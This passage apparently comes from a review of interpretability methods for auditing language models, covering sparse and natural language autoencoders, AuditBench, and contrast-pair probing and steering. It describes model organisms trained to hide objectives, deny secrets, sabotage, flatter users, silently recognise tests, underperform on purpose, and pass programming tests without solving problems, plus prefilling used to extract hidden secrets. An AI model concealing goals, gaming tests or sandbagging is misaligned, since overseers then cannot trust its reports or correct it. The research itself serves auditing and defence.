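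The natural language autoencoder had an advantage in this comparison because it started as a copy of a model that had been trained on the synthetic documents. It could draw on that knowledge even though its own training text didn't contain them. The advantage is legitimate, since an auditor with the model's weights could do the same, but it limits what the result shows about the two training methods. The tool also depends on the choice of layer. A version trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The tool's texts often contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

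### Secrets that a model uses but denies

The auditing game involved one complicated secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used simpler ones, which made it possible to compare many techniques. They trained three kinds of model organism:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
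- One gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

A smaller language model then saw one exchange with the model organism, together with the output of one technique, and tried to guess the secret. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to decide which of the many active latents to show it. They scored each latent $f$ by its average activation on the chosen tokens, multiplied by a term that favours rare latents:

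$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $d_f$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent fires. A latent with an average activation of 4 that fires on one token in ten gets half the score of a latent with an activation of 2 that fires on one in ten thousand.

When the prompts were ordinary requests, this information improved the guesses in most settings. The same information from the model before fine-tuning generally did not help, so the useful signal came from what the model learned during it. But the guesser did better with lists of tokens than with descriptions of latents, which were often too broad to identify a particular secret.

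Prefilling was the most effective technique when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. This uncovered the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Sparse autoencoders also beat a guesser who saw only the exchange, but by a smaller margin, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. For the secret word, almost nothing worked on direct questions, though prefilling did better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

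In this study, the guesser saw a tool's output only once and couldn't investigate further. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the same secrets in a longer conversation, without any special technique.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an investigating agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools in longer investigations and on many more models. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly against revealing it.

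An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three most successful tools all used prompting. Success rose to 58.0% when the model continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% with prefilling. In all three, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write its own prompts.

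Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Two other tools that use activations did somewhat better. One steers the model towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces, and the other is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each did better than chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

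The best case for sparse autoencoders was a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave it ideas for questions. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the agent didn't need it, since it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, 15 times with prefilling and 15 times with text completion.

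Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool's output could contain good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed latents about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The problem extended beyond sparse autoencoders. In two thirds of the attempts where basic text completion was available, the agent never used it.

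A stronger agent might do better with the same clues. The sparse-autoencoder tool was also fairly rigid. It returned latents from 50 fixed prompts, after a language model had filtered out latents that seemed incoherent or concerned only grammar. The agent couldn't run the autoencoder on a suspicious answer it had just received, which is how a human auditor would probably want to use it.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

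All of these tests used behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied odd behaviour that arose without such training. Their system samples 30 answers to each prompt and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error that the agent traced to misleading parameter names. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

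The measured results were used as the correct answers in a test of interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also make five calls to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. The researchers picked these tools because each had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models.

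None of the tools did better here than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and the researchers' attempts to improve the tools' results didn't change it. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could generally see both in the transcript. The tools almost never indicated that one caused the other, which was the information the predictor needed.

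### What developers report about audits before release

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an alignment assessment as well as tests of dangerous capabilities. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's interpretability work on the model, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers estimated how strongly each latent influenced the output and examined the important ones, including latents for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

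A latent like this can suggest that a model represented what it was doing as concealment, which may not be obvious from the transcript. But the descriptions have all the problems of automatic labels, and they matter to an audit mainly if they changed the researchers' conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, write that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with simply reading the transcript, so it's generally unclear how much evidence the tools added. They still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

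The clearest practical success in these audits came from natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of its activations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The finding is convincing because the data confirmed it. Searching for English prompts with foreign answers could plausibly have found the same fault, but someone would have had to suspect the data first.

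Anthropic also uses tools of this kind to detect whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a rate below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. This difference is in the expected direction, and other checks, such as making the test prompts more realistic, also changed the measurement as expected. The researchers say that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might also work, but they prefer to read activations because a deceptive model could lie and the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed.

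*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a newer system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which an agent with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts. A judge then gave 43% of them a high score for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means the tools' outputs connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. The tools failed to support this kind of causal claim in the test by Karvonen and colleagues. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Measuring that would take an experiment, such as suppressing the awareness and seeing what the model does instead.

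Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training processes, and an analysis of how developers trained the current models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) again judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

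Some direct evidence suggests that the audits can find serious problems. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human auditor and an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this was an easier test than the original auditing game. The test also evaluated the audit as a whole, so its result can't show whether a sparse autoencoder made any difference.

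### Whether model organisms are a fair test

Model organisms may be too artificial to show which tools will work on real misalignment. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two kinds of model organism without any unrelated conversations, which made tools that read activations look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten unrelated examples for every secret-related one.

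This kind of artificiality should help sparse autoencoders, so it can't easily explain why they did worse than prompting. But model organisms can also be too easy for prompting. In *AuditBench*, text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models with weaker concealment that had been trained on documents about their own behaviour. A tool that makes such models write documents has an advantage. On the hardest models, which had been trained on conversations and had stronger training in concealment, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. If real misalignment is more like these hardest models, the benchmark's overall ranking is little help in choosing a tool for an audit.

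In reply to Marks, a commenter conceded that prompting and similar methods can answer many questions about current models, but thought this might not last. A more capable model could get better at hiding things in everything it writes, while still having to represent them internally to act on them. Some evidence supports this. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replication to resist questioning, having the model continue a third-person passage almost never revealed the objective any more, but the latent for bias exploitation still fired. *AuditBench* also mentions an earlier game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

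So far, though, tools that read activations haven't had an advantage on models that are better at concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat, on average, on the *AuditBench* models with stronger concealment. Text completion still succeeded on 82.6% of attempts when the models had learned from documents. This is only a partial test of the commenter's prediction, because the models had learned not to confess under questioning and were no more capable than the others.

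Even if the prediction is right, it supports looking inside models in general, and sparse autoencoders now have competitors for that job. When agents had no training data to search, natural language autoencoders helped them find the hidden objective and sparse autoencoders did not. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they take much less compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so covering every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think sparse autoencoders might be able to cover a whole training run. Linear probes might too, but only for concepts someone has already thought to look for.

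## Contrast pairs: from contrast-consistent search to representation engineering

A linear probe for truth needs examples labelled true or false. People can't supply those labels when a model contains information that they lack, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an attempt to extract this information without labels. It doesn't reliably do this, but researchers kept its pairs of opposed statements after dropping its training rule, and comparing contrasting inputs is now a standard way to find directions in a model's activations.

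### A truth probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from a problem with how developers train language models. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Either model might still represent the truth in its activations. For example, agents that learn to lie in Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deception, may represent internally that they are lying.

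CCS looks for this representation using a logical property of truth: if a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to behave this way. The method has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). This is a contrast pair. One of the two texts is true, but nobody has to know which.
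2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), usually at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations, μ⁻, from every "No" text.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the results into probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) that each text is true.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the word at the end. The third step, normalisation, removes most of that difference by subtracting the averages, in the hope that truth is the main difference left.

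The probe trains on a loss with two terms, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

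The final prediction is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so for their tests Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model already trained on most of these datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also less sensitive than the models' outputs to the wording of the prompt.

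The most promising result came from prompts designed to mislead. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to have knowledge it wasn't expressing. However, starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt. Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on models that actively lied, because they knew of no suitable test.

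### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the losses

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses don't favour truth over other features. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters. Now take a probe with

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

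and put these values into the losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values is always 0. The probe's final prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. So a probe that detects whether a question has an even number of letters gets a perfect score.

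A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe and pick any set of questions. For those questions, replace both probabilities with 1 minus themselves. The loss stays the same but the answers flip, so one can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers one likes. (This needs a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours low probabilities.)

The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain, and a model may not represent how many letters a question has. The feature a probe finds depends on which features the model represents and how prominent they are. Only experiments could show whether truth was the most prominent one in practice.

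### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a film review, which one text in each contrast pair described as positive and the other as negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS usually identified the correct text, as did two standard methods that also need no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

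They then added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews mostly by the added word. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting values, and in many runs it identified the added word every time.

Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so a feature that recorded only that word would cancel out in the comparison. Because the word did have an effect, the activations must also have contained some combination of the word and the label before it.

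Real reviews don't end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting only whether Alice's word matched the label at the end.

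The results varied with the model and the prompt. A single mention of Alice's opinion had little effect on one instruction-trained model, but when the prompt repeated her opinion, the methods' answers matched it. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and therefore always giving the wrong answer about companies, but it didn't include her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while PCA and k-means usually gave the correct one.

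A supervised probe did well in these experiments, so the activations generally contained the right answers. But nothing in the methods without labels favoured those answers.

Burns had suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could get round this by listing them and working out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. They argued that representing what many people believe, including political groups, cultures and famous individuals, helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not help.

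They concluded that existing methods of this kind couldn't reliably find what a model knows, but that the contrast pairs might still be useful for interpretability. In this case, critics with no reputation invested in the method proposed keeping part of it.

### Why the pairs mattered more than the losses

The original paper already contained evidence that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between the activations for the two texts in each pair, then classified each question by its position along the top component. This method uses no probabilities or consistency loss, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

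Farquhar and colleagues credit the researcher Scott Emmons with concluding that contrast pairs and standard methods account for much of the performance, and that the new loss may not matter much. Their own experiments supported this, since CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated, equally accurate methods would.

Some algebra explains why the two are so close. Pick a direction, and let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along it after normalisation. PCA on the differences looks for the direction that makes the variance of X − Y as large as possible:

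$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[(X - Y)^2] - (E[X] - E[Y])^2$$

Normalisation has already set the averages E[X] and E[Y] to zero, so the last term disappears. Expanding the square leaves

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The confidence part is large when scores are far from zero, and the consistency part is large when the two texts in a pair get scores with opposite signs. For example, scores of 1 and −1 contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the average, while scores of 1 and 1 contribute 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Scores near zero contribute almost nothing.

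PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards roughly what CCS rewards, although nobody designed it to. Taking the difference within each pair builds in the consistency structure, so Farquhar and colleagues' claim that PCA ignores this structure entirely isn't quite right. They are correct, though, that CCS's special loss adds little.

The formula also shows why PCA made the same mistakes. Any feature that takes opposite values on the two texts can produce a large variance, and PCA picks the one that produces the largest. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalisation removes the most salient difference between the texts, but the next most salient one need not be knowledge.

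### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used differences between activations much more widely. They proposed studying how a model represents high-level concepts, such as honesty, risk or the pursuit of power, without first working out what its individual neurons do. They used "reading" to mean finding such a representation and "control" to mean using it to change the model's behaviour.

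Their basic reading method is linear artificial tomography, or LAT, a name that compares it to a brain scan. It has three steps:

1. **Design a stimulus and a task.** For a concept like truthfulness, the prompt shows an answer to a question and asks the model to consider how truthful it is. For a behaviour like honesty, the same statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.
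2. **Collect activations.** These usually come from the last token of the prompt, or from each token of the response if the target is a behaviour.
3. **Fit a linear model.** The method takes the difference within each pair, scales it to a standard length and runs PCA on the results. The top component is the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

To score a new text, a researcher uses the reading vector as the weights of a linear probe. As with CCS, the direction alone doesn't show which end means "true". Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to determine this and to choose a layer.

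LAT has no consistency or confidence loss, and it doesn't need opposed statements to find a concept. Random pairs of unlabelled examples often worked, presumably because the two usually differ in how much of the concept they contain.

For behaviours, the researcher knows which prompt asked for honesty, which is information that CCS was meant to do without. If every difference runs from dishonest to honest, the average difference is what the researcher wants, but PCA normally subtracts it before looking for variation. Zou and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of every second difference. Many later researchers chose a simpler solution, skipping PCA and using the average difference itself.

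Zou and colleagues could control a model by adding a reading vector to its activations, but this pushes the model in the same direction whatever the input. They also used contrast vectors, which adapt to the input. While the model is answering, they run the same input through it under two opposed instructions and add the difference between the resulting activations at each chosen layer. Contrast vectors worked considerably better than reading vectors but required extra computation for every answer, so they also trained a small add-on to the model that imitates the effect. Their control methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to 18.1 percentage points over the ordinary way of scoring it.

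On TruthfulQA, asking the model how truthful each answer was produced most of the improvement that LAT did. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% under the standard scoring, which picks the answer whose text the model gives the highest probability. Asking it to describe in words how truthful each answer was raised this to 59.2%. Reading its activations with LAT gave between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

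Zou and colleagues also report that LAT averaged 82% across six datasets, against 69% for CCS. This comparison can't show that LAT finds better directions from the same information, because they copied the CCS scores from the original paper, while LAT used new prompts and activations from a different token. Burns and colleagues had found that PCA did slightly worse than CCS on the same type of model when both used the same pairs, so the switch to PCA is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap. The prompts and the choice of token are more plausible causes.

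### Other ancestors of the method

The main idea of representation engineering is older than CCS, so representation engineering is not simply what CCS became after its refutation. Researchers found in 2013 that subtracting one word's embedding from another's could capture a relationship between the words. For example, if you subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and add that of "woman", the result is close to the embedding of "queen".

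Zou and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias in word embeddings. Bolukbasi's team took ten differences such as "she" minus "he", ran PCA on them, and found that the top component explained most of the variation. This method is very close to LAT and came six years before CCS.

Activation addition, the technique behind the "Love" minus "Hate" example, is another source. Turner and colleagues developed it through steering experiments, starting with a maze-solving AI, and published it a few months before representation engineering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares it with related methods. Activation addition uses one pair of prompts, contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs, and LAT runs PCA on those differences.

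CCS contributed a way to make pairs about truth when nobody knows the answers, by attaching both possible answers to each question. Most later work doesn't need this, because researchers know which side of each pair has the property they are studying. The continued use of contrast pairs is therefore good evidence that comparing opposed inputs is useful. It is only weak evidence that CCS was a productive idea, because the field might look much the same if Burns and colleagues had never published it.

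The technique itself has spread. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) defines representation engineering by its use of contrasting inputs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls the difference of averages a widely used technique and applies it to models that reason at length before answering. The difference of averages also had the best detection score in *AxBench*.

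### Whether the flaw survived too

LAT can still find the wrong feature, which is a milder form of the Banana and Shed problem. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average, which happens when the randomly chosen examples share a superficial feature and the top component captures it.

Zou and colleagues also ran a test similar to the Alice experiment. In their test, the user suggests an answer before asking for the model's view. With the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the suggestion lowered LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 53.9% to 37.9% when LAT used the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when it used a token from the word "truthfulness" in the prompt. The choice of token can evidently protect against such suggestions. The Alice experiment is a harder test, though, because Alice's opinion was already in the prompts used to find the direction.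 Zou and colleagues found theirs using prompts without suggestions.

Knowing which side of each pair has the property removes much of the problem. If "Banana" and "Shed" are equally common among honest and dishonest texts, they cancel out when a researcher subtracts one average from the other, but a feature that is more common on one side doesn't. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of averages can pick up topic, writing style or length unless researchers balance these, and that some imbalance may remain even if they try.

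Closely matched pairs are the best protection against unrelated differences, but they aren't always available. A common substitute is to compare examples of a behaviour with the average of the whole dataset, which makes such differences more likely.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how badly steering can go wrong. They studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that accepted almost any conclusion as following from its premise. Told that Alice is married to Bob, it agreed that Alice is married to Alice. They subtracted the average activations on questions the model got wrong from the average on those it got right, and added the difference to the model's activations near the end of the network. The model then answered all questions of this kind correctly.

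The vector had captured a preference for the label "contradiction" rather than repairing the model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos found this when they added it on questions the model could already answer, such as whether Bob is a friend of Alice if Alice is a friend of Bob. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model kept answering "contradiction". Just raising that label's score had the same effect on three other datasets, and a vector made with PCA did almost as much damage.

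The model was small, and building the vector from right and wrong answers that had different labels made this problem likely. Vectors from well-matched pairs may not fail in the same way. But the original result looked like a complete success, and the problem appeared only when the vector was tested on questions that needed no repair.

### Steering that works on some inputs and backfires on others

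Matched pairs can also produce unreliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets about a chat model's behaviour and attitudes. Each pair was one question with two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. They averaged the differences in activations over 250 pairs and used that average to steer Llama 2 7B.

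On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but for about a third of the test questions it made that answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

The average worked well on datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, but badly where they were scattered, presumably because the model didn't represent the behaviour there as a single direction. With more than one pair, a researcher can measure this agreement before steering, which helps to predict which datasets will work badly.

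Braun and colleagues also made vectors for the same behaviour using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly unrelated) to 0.86. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found *the* direction a model uses for a concept.

A direction that steers badly doesn't show that the information is missing either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where the two groups of activations overlap heavily along the line between their averages, but a linear classifier can still separate them fairly well using a different direction.

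### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) present the most direct recent challenge to the original aim of CCS in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B on both "Yes" and "No" as answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones, using the correct answers as labels.

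A probe like this might learn only which answer the model is expected to give. To avoid this, they included "opposite day" prompts, in which the model is supposed to give wrong answers, and trained the probe to identify the factual answer anyway.

They then replayed written conversations to the model and applied the probe at different points. In one conversation, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on general questions, but on questions about chakras it reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on these questions also fell, from 77.8% to zero.

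A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, though the right answers are more debatable. When the text was an argument between two AIs, the scores swung depending on which one was speaking. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. This fits the suspicion that truth probes may pick up the beliefs of simulated characters. The effect was stronger in the larger Gemma models than in the smallest one.

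They also tested CCS probes, keeping only the 70 out of 100 that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly outside a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general questions, which the labelled probe could still classify.

Steering had a similar weakness. A direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" in an empty conversation made it more likely to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras. This kind of steering still worked roughly as intended after the conversation about consciousness, so success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

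Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that would reveal what a model knows when its outputs are false. In the chakra conversation, the probe's scores moved with the outputs, so it would have scored as true the statements it was supposed to catch. Neither labels nor training on opposite-day prompts prevented this. A better method for finding a truth direction in short prompts won't be enough if the direction represents something else fifty messages later.

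## Contrast-consistent search as a baseline for other probes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't reliably find what a model knows, but researchers still run it, mostly to show that a newer method works better. This use is modest and does little to protect anyone's reputation. Those researchers are usually promoting the newer method, so they have little reason to tune CCS carefully. The comparison is more or less useful depending on how they ran CCS and what else they tested.

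### Coherent labels instead of coherent activations

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, the closest thing CCS has to a successor. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, was also a co-author of this one. Like CCS, the new method aims to use a model's knowledge without human labels, but it does not use the model's activations. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's own predictions.

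Suppose a researcher wants to mark thousands of claims as true or false. The method gives any complete labelling D a score with two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ for a claim $x_i$ when its prompt contains the other claims with their labels:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims})$$

The other part, I(D), counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The overall score is

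$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where α sets the balance between the two.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second makes the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two are mixed, favouring either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so the labels don't help to predict each other. The other two are coherent, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The model gives a higher probability to the coherent labelling that favours honesty, because it has learned what "harmless" means. CCS can't choose between the two coherent labellings, since its loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true".

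Thousands of claims have too many possible labellings to score them all, so the method searches. It starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

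| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximisation | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: is this response better than that one? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The new method beat the labels supplied with Alpaca, which came from crowdworkers, with one judgement per example. A version adapted to large datasets was also used to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was worse at maths and coding.

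Wen and colleagues helped CCS somewhat by reporting its best layer and the better of its two directions, both of which require labels to identify. But CCS trains only a linear probe, while the new method's figures come from a fine-tuned model, so some of the gap may be due to the extra training rather than better labels. This matters little, because the main comparisons were with prompting and with supplied labels, and the CCS results are in an appendix.

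Consistency still plays a supporting role in this method, though Wen and colleagues attribute their success mainly to mutual predictability. Without the rule against contradictions, the method did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, it almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label, which makes the labels very easy to predict from each other.

### Whether the successor also finds the wrong feature

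Wen and colleagues acknowledge Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy CCS's losses as well as truth does. They write that mutual predictability addresses this objection, but it isn't obvious why. Labels that record whether Alice agrees with each claim would also be easy to predict from one another. Mutual predictability should favour whichever concept the model learns most easily from labelled examples, and that need not be truth.

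Their own test of the method's limits fits this. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. The failure is unsurprising, because no method could have identified this preference without labels, but it confirms that the method can find only concepts that are already prominent for the task.

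The case is harder when the model is prompted for truth but something else is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on CCS, PCA and several newer methods. In place of internal coherence maximisation, they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found to produce labels about as accurate. In this method, the model labels the examples, then labels them again with its previous labels included in the prompts.

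In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence stating what a professor believed the answer was, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had odd punctuation instead, and within 2 when one was in an unusual tense. One would expect this pattern if the methods follow whatever is most prominent, since a professor's opinion probably affects a language model more than tense does.

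Another experiment used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Nearly every method, including the stand-in, still sorted statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions.

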